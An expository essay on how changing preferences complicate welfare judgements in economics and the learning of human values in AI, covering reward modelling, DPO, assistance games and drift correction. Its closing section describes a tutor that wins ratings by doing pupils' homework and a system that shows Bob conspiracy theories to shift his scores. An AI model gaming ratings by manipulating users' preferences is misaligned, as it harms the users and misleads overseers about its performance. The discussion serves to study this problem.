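Despite these influences, people's preferences partly persist from one year to the next. Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger (2015) measured people's patience over two years by offering them real choices between money sooner and more money later. The overall pattern of choices hardly changed, and individuals' choices were strongly correlated across years by the standards of such research. Some people's choices did shift, but the shifts were unrelated to changes in their income or family circumstances. Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch's review *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (2018) finds that attitudes to risk are moderately stable, but less so than standard theory assumes.

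Willingness to help others can last too. Fredrik Carlsson, Olof Johansson-Stenman and Pham Khanh Nam (2014) followed villagers in Vietnam for several years and found that those who gave more towards a bridge also tended to give more in later experiments. But how stable this willingness appears depends on how it is measured. In data from Paraguay, Yating Chuang and Laura Schechter (2015) found that answers to survey questions about social preferences were much steadier than behaviour in experimental games.

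People's answers may vary because the measurements are noisy, as in the free-choice experiments. If random error contributes as much to the differences between people's scores as their real preferences do, two rounds of measurement will correlate at only 0.5, even if nobody's preferences have changed. Data can also make preferences look steadier than they are. Jacobs reports that records of consumption over time rarely contradict revealed preference theory, while laboratory experiments have found many violations. Incomes rose during most of the periods recorded, so people often couldn't have afforded their later purchases in earlier years, and their earlier choices could hardly conflict with the later ones.

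The German survey followed 2,327 people from 1997 to 2017. The gap between East and West in this group did not change significantly on any of the five questions after 2002. An economist studying those fifteen years could have treated the gap as fixed, although it most likely came from the regime that the East Germans had lived under.

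## Judging welfare when preferences change

It is hard to judge whether a change has made someone better off if it also altered the preferences she would use to judge it. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares this to measuring a table with a ruler whose length depends on the table.

### One move, four standards

Suppose a woman who lives in the city values a year of city life at 10 and a year of country life at 6. After a year in the country, she values country life at 10 and city life at 6. Before she moves, she expects to lose 4 a year. A year later, she thinks she has gained 4 a year. If she then returned to the city, she would again expect a loss and later see a gain, although she would be back where she started.

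Now suppose she must choose between ten years in the city and ten years in the country.

| Standard | Ten years in the city | Ten years in the country | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| City preferences throughout | 100 | 60 | City |
| Country preferences throughout | 60 | 100 | Country |
| The preferences she has each year | 100 | 96 | City |
| Agreement between city and country preferences | – | – | No verdict |

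Judging a person's welfare by her earlier preferences protects her from anyone who might talk her into a different life. But it also means that she should stay wherever she starts and can never gain by coming to like something new.

If a person deciding whether to move will be glad of her choice either way, her later preferences give no guidance, because they depend on what she does.

Adding up the value of each year seems fairer, but it assumes that a 10 in the country is worth as much as a 10 in the city. She gets 6 in her first year in the country and 10 in each of the other nine, which makes 96. Utility numbers normally represent only a ranking, so 20 and 12 would describe her country preferences just as well as 10 and 6. Moving would then score 186, and with 5 and 3 it would score 51. She would make the same choices in each place whichever numbers we used.

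A unanimity rule avoids this comparison by counting one life as better only if both sets of preferences rank it higher. Dixit and Norman took this approach to advertising, judging it by tastes both before and after. The rule cannot choose between the city and the country, but if she would value a seaside town at 11 whichever place she had lived in, the town counts as better than both.

### When people come to want what they get

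The usual case for markets is that they supply what people most want, given what it costs to produce. In *A Radical Analysis of Welfare Economics and Individual Development*, Herbert Gintis (1972) questioned this case, arguing that economic institutions also shape what people want. If a developer builds only country houses, the residents may come to prefer the country, and supply will match demand. But supply might have matched demand equally well if the developer had built only city flats. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, credit Gintis as the first to ask whether such a match matters morally.

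Gintis also gave weight to people's preferences about their own preferences, which Hirschman later called metapreferences. For example, someone may wish she cared more for poetry, because it is cheap and people who love it seem to get a lot out of it. Gintis therefore thought economists should judge institutions partly by how well they help people develop. He compared Alcoholics Anonymous to a steel plant, since each lets people achieve together something they could not achieve alone.

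But people's wishes for better preferences are also shaped by their upbringing. A woman may wish she were more ambitious because she grew up among ambitious people, or less ambitious because she grew up in a convent. If we distrust her ordinary preferences because institutions formed them, we need a reason to trust these wishes more. Von Weizsäcker makes the related objection that theories based on preferences over preferences treat the higher-level preferences as fixed, which is the assumption these theories were meant to replace.

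### Chains of improvement

Von Weizsäcker tries to do without higher-level preferences. He calls preferences adaptive if a person who prefers a new option before she has it still prefers it once she is used to it. If someone in Berlin would rather live in Paris, for example, her preferences are adaptive only if she still prefers Paris after settling there. People with fixed preferences meet this condition. So does the woman in the city-country example, who never wants to leave the place she is used to, but a person who always wants to be somewhere else does not.

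People with adaptive preferences tend to favour what they already have. Von Weizsäcker rejects the conclusion that everyone should therefore stay where they are. He asks whether a person who would refuse a large change could reach the same result through small steps, each an improvement by the preferences she has when she takes it.

To see how this could happen, suppose the woman can divide her week between the two places. Let *s* be the share of the week she spends in the country and *r* the share she is used to, and let her life be worth

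10 + *s* − 5(*s* − *r*)².

In this slightly changed version of the original example, country life is worth 11 once she is used to it. Moving there all at once still lowers her value from 10 to 6 at first. But if she spends only a tenth of the week there, her value rises to 10.05, and then to 10.1 once she is used to it. Each further tenth is another improvement, and after ten steps she lives in the country full time. She cannot return in the same way, because every step back towards the city makes her worse off. Country life is therefore better in von Weizsäcker's sense.

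This standard would be useless if a chain of improvements could lead back to its start. That can't happen in the example, because the value of the life she is used to rises with every step. Each improvement takes her to a life that is worth more to her than the one she is used to, and getting used to the new life only adds to its value.

Von Weizsäcker proves a more general result for a model in which preferences depend on a person's own consumption in the previous period. Adaptive preferences rule out circular chains if three conditions hold:

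- Small changes in the options or in her preferences do not overturn a strict preference.
- She always prefers having more of every good.
- When two sets of preferences give different indifference curves through the same bundle of goods, those curves meet nowhere else.

With more than two goods, he also needs to assume that whenever a chain leads from *x* to *z* through *y*, some mixture of *x* and *z* would also work as the middle step.

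He uses an example with three options, which we can think of as cities, to show why such conditions are necessary. Someone used to Berlin ranks Paris first, then Berlin, then Rome. Once used to Paris, she ranks Rome first, then Paris, then Berlin. Once used to Rome, she ranks Berlin first, then Rome, then Paris. Her preferences are adaptive, since she never regrets a move, yet she goes from Berlin to Paris to Rome and back to Berlin, with each move improving her life.

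Von Weizsäcker also proves a converse. Suppose that no chain is circular, and that what a person eventually buys at given prices does not depend on the preferences she started with. Then there is a fixed function *V* such that *V*(*y*) is greater than *V*(*x*) exactly when a chain of improvements leads from *x* to *y*. An economist could use *V* much like an ordinary utility function even though her preferences keep changing. But the woman in the original example fails the second condition, because with the same income and prices she settles wherever she began. Von Weizsäcker accepts that such people may end up with the best nearby option and miss a better one further away.

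### Pollak's smoker

Pollak had already criticised this approach in 1976, partly on technical grounds, after von Weizsäcker proposed an early version of it for two goods. Pollak proved that, in a standard linear model of habit, a long-run utility function exists only in the narrow class of cases where the consumer's short-run utility is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms for each good.

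His other objection applies even when the function exists. A non-smoker might prefer not smoking to smoking three packs of cigarettes a day, but still like half a pack. Once used to half a pack, he would prefer a whole one, and so on until he smokes three. Each step is an improvement by the preferences he has at the time. Albert and Hahnel quote Pollak as "loath to conclude" that the smoker ends up better off. Pollak thought that someone who accepts the small steps but refuses the large one probably doesn't understand how habits form.

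The smoker's path has the same form as the woman's gradual move to the country. If we think she gained and he lost, we must be judging by something other than the chain of improvements, such as his health.

Von Weizsäcker's answer depends on his Improvement Axiom, the assumption that people who know their preferences will change still prefer a series of improvements to staying as they are. He considers this a weak assumption, and it is plausible for someone whose income rises every year. But a non-smoker who foresaw smoking three packs a day might well refuse the first half pack. The absence of circular chains of improvements makes his standard consistent but doesn't show that it measures welfare.

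In *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis*, Pollak (1978) drew a distinction, quoted by Albert and Hahnel, between conditional and unconditional preferences. A conditional preference ranks options for someone with a given history, such as a smoker choosing how many packs to buy. An unconditional preference ranks combinations of options and histories, such as smoking with a habit and abstaining without one. Economists need only conditional preferences to predict demand, but they need unconditional ones to judge welfare. Pollak held that market behaviour cannot reveal unconditional preferences. He also noted that if tastes are malleable enough, the theorem that competitive markets give people what they want may merely reflect a tendency for "people [to] come to want what they get".

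### Counting only choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel take a more cautious approach in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; final version 2009). They judge welfare directly from choices and make no claim about the preferences behind them. They count one option as better than a second if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the conditions. They call a condition "ancillary" if it may affect her choice but should not matter to someone judging the outcome. Examples are the way a shop presents its goods and an arbitrary number she has just seen.

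Suppose a student would pay up to $8 for a bottle of wine after seeing a low number, and up to $20 after seeing a high one. At a price of $5 he buys it in both cases, so Bernheim and Rangel would conclude that buying is better for him. At $25 he never buys it, so they would conclude that going without is better. At $12 he buys it only after seeing the high number, so they would draw no conclusion.

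They prove that these strict comparisons never form a circle, however erratic a person's choices are, provided the choices considered include some from every finite set of options. So, unlike von Weizsäcker, they do not need to assume that preferences are adaptive. By their standard, no choice that counts as evidence is a mistake, and they show that every other standard with this property makes fewer comparisons.

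For the woman in the city, the result depends on whether her year in the country is an ancillary condition. If it is, her choices conflict and neither place is better. But Bernheim and Rangel would not treat hunger as ancillary, because it affects what a meal is worth to the eater. A fondness for the country seems more like hunger than like an arbitrary number. If we treat it that way, we have to compare living in the country when used to the country with living in the city when used to the city. Her choice of where to spend one year does not reveal how she would rank those two lives.

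Asking her which of her choices should count doesn't help much either, because if she answers in the city, we learn only what she thinks there. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is just another choice made under particular conditions.

Bernheim and Rangel would allow economists to discard some choices, such as those of American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way and step into traffic, because these visitors have misunderstood their situation. Discarding such choices does not resolve the woman's case, since she has not misunderstood hers. The more people's choices vary with their histories, the less Bernheim and Rangel can conclude about whether a change of history is good for those people.

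Consistent choices can also be misleading about welfare. Someone who has faced poor options all her life may make the same choice under every condition an economist can observe.

### Wanting less because less is available

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox loses nothing by his own preferences, since he no longer wants grapes, but he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them. Elster argued that the satisfaction of such wants is a poor measure of welfare. He used "adaptive preference" more narrowly than von Weizsäcker, for wants that adjust to constraints without the person intending it.

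Elster distinguished this from deliberately changing one's own character, and also from learning. A preference acquired by learning about both options should survive when circumstances change back, whereas the fox might want grapes again as soon as someone lowered the branch. By this test, the woman in the city-country example has not simply learned that the country is better, because her preference reverses whenever she moves. Unlike the fox, though, she is free to live in either place, so she is not making do without something she can't have.

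The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that critics had dismissed too many adaptive preferences, since many are rational and worth pursuing. He proposed to separate good ones from bad by whether the person endorses them. Someone who failed to become a pianist and grew to love teaching may know how this happened and still be glad of it, and it would be odd to tell her that her enjoyment doesn't count. But the constraint that made someone content may also have made her endorse being content. Her endorsement is better evidence if she knows about the alternatives and can imagine having wanted them.

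The economist Amartya Sen wrote about people with far less choice. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), he argued that severely deprived people may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, and that a measure of satisfaction will then understate how badly off they are. Suppose a woman who cannot leave her village values life there at 10, the same number as the woman who could leave the city but prefers to stay. Sen would distinguish them by their capabilities, meaning what each is able to do and be.

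Martha Nussbaum developed this into a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, whether or not they ask for them. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who put up with an abusive marriage for years, and Jayamma, who accepted lower pay than the men at the brick kiln where she worked. Nussbaum thinks the women's acceptance should not excuse their treatment.

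Whoever writes the list, however, may overrule the people it is supposed to help. Nussbaum reduces this danger by asking governments to provide opportunities without forcing anyone to take them. This works well for adults, who can decline schooling, but less well for a child whose parents and government disagree about what she should learn to want.

In cases like Jayamma's, whether the worker's preferences have adapted is also a question of fact. A worker who accepts unequal pay may want equal pay but know that she would lose her job if she asked for it. Her preferences have then not adapted, and an ordinary economist can explain her choice by her limited options. One could test this by offering her equal pay at no risk. If she accepted, her limited options were the problem. We would have to decide whether to respect the preference itself only if she refused because she thought she deserved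 less.

### Past and future selves

If someone's desires matter whenever she has them, her past desires should count too. The philosopher Derek Parfit tested this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined that when he was young, he had most wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. Now he no longer wants it. It seems absurd that he should write poems to satisfy a desire he has lost, yet most people think they should provide for desires they don't have yet.

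Parfit considered the reply that a person may ignore past desires based on values he has since rejected. This works for the lapsed poet, but it favours whatever values a person holds at the moment. In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit land signs a document that will give it to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it, even if he later begs her to. If a person's current values always override his past ones, she should release him if he asks in middle age. Many people would think that she should keep her promise.

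L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a child, change what a person cares about and also teach her things she could not have known otherwise. On this view, the woman in the city cannot work out in advance that country life will be worth 10 to her. Paul suggests that such a person might decide by asking whether she wants to discover who she will become.

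The woman could ask people who have already moved. Their reports are useful evidence of how satisfied she would be, even if she can't imagine country life. But their 10 is by the standards of people used to the country, so the problem of comparing it with her 10 in the city remains.

Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this to public policy in *"As Judged by Themselves"* (2019). Supporters of nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented, often say that nudges should make people better off as judged by themselves. Suppose a government assigns new teachers to country schools unless they ask for the city. Those who go to the country may later be glad of it, but they might have been equally glad of a city school if that had been the default, so their own judgment does not show which default is better.

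The problem arises only with nudges that change what people care about. A clearer warning on a medicine bottle, for example, helps people get what they already want, so it doesn't raise the problem. Even when preferences change, the standard can rule out policies that people would reject both before and after the change.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person should take a weighted average of the values held by her past, present and future selves. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the woman in the city gives a weight *w* to her present self and the rest to the self she will be after the move. If country life will eventually be worth 11 to her, moving scores

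6*w* + 11(1 − *w*) = 11 − 5*w*.

Staying scores 10, because her present and future selves would both value the city at 10. She should therefore move if *w* is below 0.2. This approach resembles the mindset flexibility model of Bernheim and colleagues, but they used their weights to explain what people do, whereas Pettigrew asks what people ought to do.

His method gives a definite answer where unanimity gives none, and it allows compromise between someone's earlier and later values. But she must decide how much weight each self deserves, and her selves may disagree about that too. She must also put all their values on one scale. If 22 represented her country self's satisfaction just as accurately as 11 does, moving would score 22 − 16*w*, and she should move whenever *w* was below 0.75.

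### What a fixed utility function leaves open

Becker's extended utility function may seem to provide the common scale because it includes a person's history and never changes. For the woman in the original example, it would contain four numbers.

| | Used to the city | Used to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Living in the city | 10 | 6 |
| Living in the country | 6 | 10 |

We can learn about the first column from her choices when she is used to the city, and about the second from her choices when she is used to the country, but neither set of choices lets us compare the columns. If we added 20 to both numbers in the second column, or subtracted 5 from them, she would make the same choice in each state, but these changes would reverse any conclusion about whether it is better to be a settled city-dweller or a settled country-dweller. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with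 Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, likewise note that adding a person's preferences and moods to a formal description of the world does not settle what an AI system should do for her.

A follower of Becker can reply that a forward-looking person makes the missing comparison herself. When she decides whether to move to the country for ten years, she is choosing between whole lives, including the preferences that come with them. Suppose we measure her values in money, and the smallest single payment she would accept to move is 4. Staying in the city is worth 100 to her, or 10 a year. Moving is worth the payment of 4, plus 6 for the first year, plus nine more years at some value *v*. These add up to 100 only if *v* is 10, so she considers a settled year in the country exactly as good as a year in the city.

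This is a strong reply, and Pollak conceded much of it. Albert and Hahnel quote him as agreeing that if people recognised how habits would change them, it would be appropriate to judge their welfare by their utility over time. Albert and Hahnel think economists should start from this case, because welfare economics usually assumes that people are rational.

We can also test whether her decisions follow from a single function by asking, once she has settled in the country, what payment she would need to return to the city for ten years. If they do, the payments for the two moves should add up to 8, leaving aside the expense of moving. Each move leaves her 4 worse off in the first year, and whatever she expects to gain over the next nine years by going, she should expect to lose by coming back. If she asks for 8 each time, she favours the place she is used to even when she looks ten years ahead,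 and the economist has two comparisons of city and country instead of one.

The reply also requires her to predict her own preferences well. Van den Bijgaart (2018) discusses evidence that people find this difficult and tend to expect their future preferences to resemble their present ones, an error called projection bias. If the woman assumed she would always value country life at 6, she would ask for 40 before moving. An economist who took this as an informed choice would conclude that settled country life was worth only 6 to her, when it would be worth 10. Pollak's smoker may make the opposite mistake and accept the first half pack because he doesn't foresee the other two and a half.

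Not everyone gets to choose between the two sets of preferences. A woman who grew up in the country already has one of them by the time she can decide where to live. This matters little if she would compare the two lives in the same way wherever she had grown up. Otherwise, the people who decided where she grew up also determined how she would compare them.

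## Where methods of learning human values assume fixed preferences

A developer who wants an AI system to act for the woman in the city needs to estimate what she wants. Inverse reinforcement learning, reward modelling and assistance games all do this by fitting a single reward function to choices she made at different times. They assume that the same function explains every choice in the data and will still describe her preferences when the system acts.

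### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from what a person does and works back to a reward function that would explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, review its history. The first versions, from the early 2000s, looked for the reward function under which the person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later versions allow for mistakes. They suppose that a person chooses option *c* with probability proportional to

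e^(β*U*(*c*)),

where *U*(*c*) is the reward she can expect from *c*, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always chooses the best.

Suppose a system watches the concert-goer for a year. For each candidate reward function, it works out how probable each evening's choice would have been, multiplies the probabilities together, and keeps the function with the highest result. The multiplication step assumes that her preferences are fixed, because the system uses the same function for January and December. If she chose dinners until June and concerts from July, the best-fitting function describes her as nearly indifferent between them.

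Developers can use a reward function, rather than copy her behaviour, to let a system act in situations she has never faced. An error in the function then affects the system's actions in those situations too.

### Learning from comparisons

Reward modelling, the fitting of scores to people's choices between answers, usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

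*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))),

where *r* is the reward. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, she prefers A about 73 per cent of the time. Economists will recognise the formula, since, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, it is a binary logit, a standard model of choice between two options.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the original procedure as a cycle in which developers collect comparisons of the system's recent behaviour, fit the reward model to them, train the system with that model, and start again. This cycle could follow changing preferences if developers dropped the old comparisons. But according to *Beyond Static Models* (2026), traditional training of language models assumes a single pass over a fixed set of comparisons.

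Suppose a user chooses between detailed and brief answers. In spring she picks the detailed answer 80 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39. By autumn she knows the subject and picks the brief answer 80 per cent of the time. If the developers pool 300 comparisons from spring and 100 from autumn, the detailed answer wins 260 out of 400, or 65 per cent. The fitted difference is 0.62 in favour of detail, which doesn't match her preference in either season, and the system will give detailed answers to someone who now wants brief ones. Collecting more data in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

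Direct preference optimisation avoids training a separate reward model. Developers keep a reference copy of the language model and train another copy to make the preferred answers more probable, compared with the reference, and the rejected answers less so. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, set out the reward that this implies:

*r*(*x*, *a*) = τ ln[π(*a*|*x*) / π_ref(*a*|*x*)] + a constant for each prompt.

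Here π(*a*|*x*) is the probability that the trained model gives answer *a* to prompt *x*, π_ref(*a*|*x*) is the same probability for the reference model, and τ controls how strongly training keeps the trained model close to the reference model. The constant cancels out when we compare two answers to the same prompt. If τ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the detailed answer and halves that of the brief one, the implied difference in reward is ln 4, or about 1.39.

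Developers then put this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit it to the same comparisons. With the spring and autumn data, they would again get 0.62. Son and colleagues point out that both methods assume the reward does not change over time, so a real change in preference looks like errors in the data.

### Assistance games

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, a person and an AI system share a reward function that only the person knows. The system does best by finding out what she wants, so it has a reason to watch her, ask questions and accept correction. In the standard version, her reward function stays fixed, and only the system's beliefs about it change.

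Suppose the system starts with even odds that the concert-goer prefers concerts to dinners, and correctly assumes that she picks what she prefers 80 per cent of the time. Each concert multiplies the odds that she prefers concerts by 4. After ten concerts in a row, they are about a million to one. If her preference then changes, she has to choose ten dinners in a row to bring the odds back to even. Until then, the system will treat the dinners as probable mistakes.

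If the system instead allowed a 5 per cent chance that her preference switched between one evening and the next, it would never assign more than about 98 per cent probability to either preference, and it would reverse its conclusion after she chose dinner twice in a row. That reversal would sometimes be wrong, because a woman who still prefers concerts will choose dinner on both of two given evenings 4 per cent of the time.

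*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a modified approach in which people gradually discover their own preferences. Their behaviour can then change while their true preferences stay fixed, much as the taste of Stigler and Becker's listener stays fixed while the listener's skill grows. The paper contrasts this with genuine value change, where the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

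Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, classified 94 papers and judged that 53 per cent treated values as static. This figure is very rough, because two readers of the same paper agreed on this question only 51 per cent of the time. They agreed much more often on whether a paper used preferences to stand in for values, and judged that 82 per cent of the papers did.

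### One listening record, two explanations

Even a system that detects a change may be unable to identify what changed. Suppose a music service records that a listener's hours rise from 1 a week to 2, and each hour costs her 20 in lost earnings. Her skill may have doubled while her taste stayed the same, as in the earlier example with a demand elasticity of 2. Or her taste may have changed, so that she wants twice as much enjoyment as before at any price, with no change in skill. Both models predict two hours next week and the same response to a change in her wage.

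The table measures her net benefit as what the enjoyment is worth to her in money, minus the cost of her time.

| | Before | After, if skill grew | After, if taste changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of listening | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Units of enjoyment | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Net benefit by her original taste | 20 | 40 | 16.6 |
| Net benefit by her taste at the time | 20 | 40 | 40 |

If her skill grew, she is better off by 20, judged by the taste she always had. If her taste changed, she is worse off by 3.4, judged by her old taste, and the new figure of 40 can't be compared with the old 20, just as the value of country life couldn't be compared with that of city life. A service whose measure of success is how well it predicts her hours will score the same in both cases.

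Her hours also don't show what she would have done without the service. Its recommendations may have trained her ear or changed her taste, or a musical friend may have done either. Developers could estimate the service's effect by withholding it from some listeners at random and comparing their hours with everyone else's. But unless they measured skill separately, they still wouldn't know whether the service had affected skill or taste.

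### Separating preferences from mistakes

Both explanations assume that the listener spends as much time on music as is best for her. Without that assumption, her behaviour is compatible with any preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and errors. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The listener may love music and choose well, hate music and be wrong every time about how to avoid it, or want nothing and go to concerts by reflex.

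More observation can't settle the matter, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle it either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together. If the woman acts by reflex, the program need only describe her behaviour and add a reward of zero. Every other explanation has to reproduce the same behaviour, so its program can hardly be much shorter. The explanation that she hates music and always errs takes only slightly more code than the explanation that she loves it and chooses well, since the program just reverses the sign of both parts.

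Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the reflex account, because it has to specify the strength of each bias. They support this by pointing to people's disagreements about what counts as rational. Their formal results hold only for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

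People nevertheless judge what others want every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these assumptions normative and argue that developers have to supply them, because they can't be learned from behaviour alone, however much of it is observed. One such assumption can be that preferences stay fixed for a time. This lets a system treat a single reversed choice as a mistake, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the woman has always hated music.

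A learned reward function may also contain more than preferences. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a record of a person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions. A buyer who wrongly believes that a face cream works will rate it highly, and the reward model will store her mistake as one of her values. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on the judgements of a man who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging these patterns even if he would have come to question them.

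### Correcting for drift

Preferences often drift for reasons that have nothing to do with the system. Son and colleagues therefore give older comparisons less weight. In their version of direct preference optimisation, a comparison's weight is γ^*k*, where *k* is the number of time steps between it and the newest data. With γ at 0.95, a comparison 45 steps older than the newest counts about a tenth as much.

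If the 300 spring comparisons in the earlier example had a tenth of their normal weight, the detailed answer would win only 34 per cent of the weighted total. The system would then correctly favour brief answers, though less strongly than the user does. If her preference had never changed, the weighting would have made the 400 comparisons only about as informative as 164 equally weighted ones.

Son and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using data spread over 100 time steps. In one test, the opinions in the data moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Their method predicted the latest preferences correctly more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for standard methods. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference. When preferences changed suddenly near the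 end, the advantage was as much as 20 percentage points. When preferences did not change, the method did as well as the standard one.

These results show that the weighting works when developers know that preferences have drifted. But all the drift was artificial. In some tests the researchers created it by switching from one automatic scorer to another, and in one group of tests they chose γ using the date of the switch, which a developer would not normally know.

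A developer also has to decide whether people have changed or are inconsistent. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six choices within and across sessions, and analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

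Keswani and colleagues fitted models to each person's answers in different sessions and found that the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. This suggests that some people's way of deciding had shifted, since constant carelessness would make any two sessions disagree equally often. But the shift may not have been a considered change of values. Some participants came to use fewer of the patients' characteristics, perhaps because they had decided what mattered or because they were tired of the survey. Giving more weight to recent answers would improve the estimate of their values in the first case and worsen it in the second.

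Other methods leave the trained reward model unchanged and give it examples of what a person currently prefers. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) both do this. The second was designed for differences between people, but still gives each type of person a fixed reward function. Using it to track one person's preferences over time would require recent examples, and someone would again have to decide how recent they must be.

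An assistant with a memory can update its estimate of a user's values over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this estimate as a moving average, which closes a fraction λ of the gap between the estimate and the user's present values at each step. If λ is 0.1 and her values change once, the estimate takes seven steps to get halfway to her new values. A higher λ shortens the delay but makes the estimate follow passing moods. The delay matters more if the assistant also influences her, because the assistant then pulls her back towards values she was leaving.

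An assistant with a record of past conversations can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Some users' preferences changed after a life event, such as becoming a chief executive. These users mentioned the event but didn't say what they now preferred. Models then had to pick the reply that best suited the user from five options. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 models tested on the full set, was right 52.8 per cent of the time.

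When preferences had changed, on average 29.2 per cent of the models' wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were evenly spread. Accuracy was only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so outdated preferences explain only a small part of the models' errors. The newer Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5 per cent on 200 questions about changed preferences, and did no better when given only the relevant conversations. Adding a sentence to those conversations in which the user stated the change raised its accuracy by 11 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 22.

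Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. They counted a planned event, such as a new experience, as changing someone's preferences if two to five of six related ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By this measure, 17.5 per cent of events changed preferences, so an assistant that assumed a change after every event would usually be wrong. Asking the user would often work better, especially since current models respond well when told about a change.

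### When a fixed reward is good enough

A fixed reward is a sound approximation if the task ends before the person is likely to change and success does not depend much on her history or mood. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider fixed preferences a reasonable assumption for short interactions that can be separated from their wider social context. They also accept a single reward score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving a mathematics exercise, where people usually know how to weigh their aims against each other.

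The figures from Li and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how preferences change over time. If a person had one planned event every two weeks, and each had an independent 17.5 per cent chance of shifting her preferences, she would have only about an 8 per cent chance of going six months without a shift. This overstates the rate of change, since some of the shifts are probably noise in the ratings. Even so, a reward function that is safe to use for an afternoon's work may be badly out of date by the end of the year.

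Treating preferences as fixed is an even safer approximation when results can be checked. A computer program passes or fails a given set of tests regardless of who evaluates it. Much ordinary reward modelling comes close to this, because developers often ask raters whether an answer is truthful or follows the instructions, rather than what they would like for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such ratings reflect standards for particular kinds of task more than anyone's personal preferences.

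A mathematics tutor can use the same test of a correct answer for years, but how much help a pupil wants is less stable because it depends on what she has already learned, including from the tutor.

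## Why a system that serves preferences can gain by changing them

Suppose developers train a mathematics tutor to earn high ratings from its pupils. The tutor can earn them by teaching well, or by doing the pupils' homework until they get used to it and rate anything harder as unhelpful. Training that rewards only the ratings rewards both approaches.

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues analysed this problem with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which extends the Markov decision process, the usual model of sequential decisions. In the standard model, a system observes the state of the world, chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

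The dynamic-reward model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything in her that affects how she evaluates an outcome. Formally, the model is

⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩.

*S* is the set of states of the world, Θ the set of a person's cognitive states, and *A* the set of actions. *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* and θ to *s*′ and θ′, so an action can change the person as well as the world. *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that someone in cognitive state θ gives to the step from *s* to *s*′ under action *a*. She can score any step, including one she would go through in a different cognitive state, so the model can represent someone who is horrified today by something she would enjoy if she changed.

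### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His scores depend on his state.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob's score | 100 | −100 |

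One way to judge a policy is to score each step by the person's reward function at that moment and add up the scores:

Σ *R*_θ(*t*)(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*), *s*(*t*+1)).

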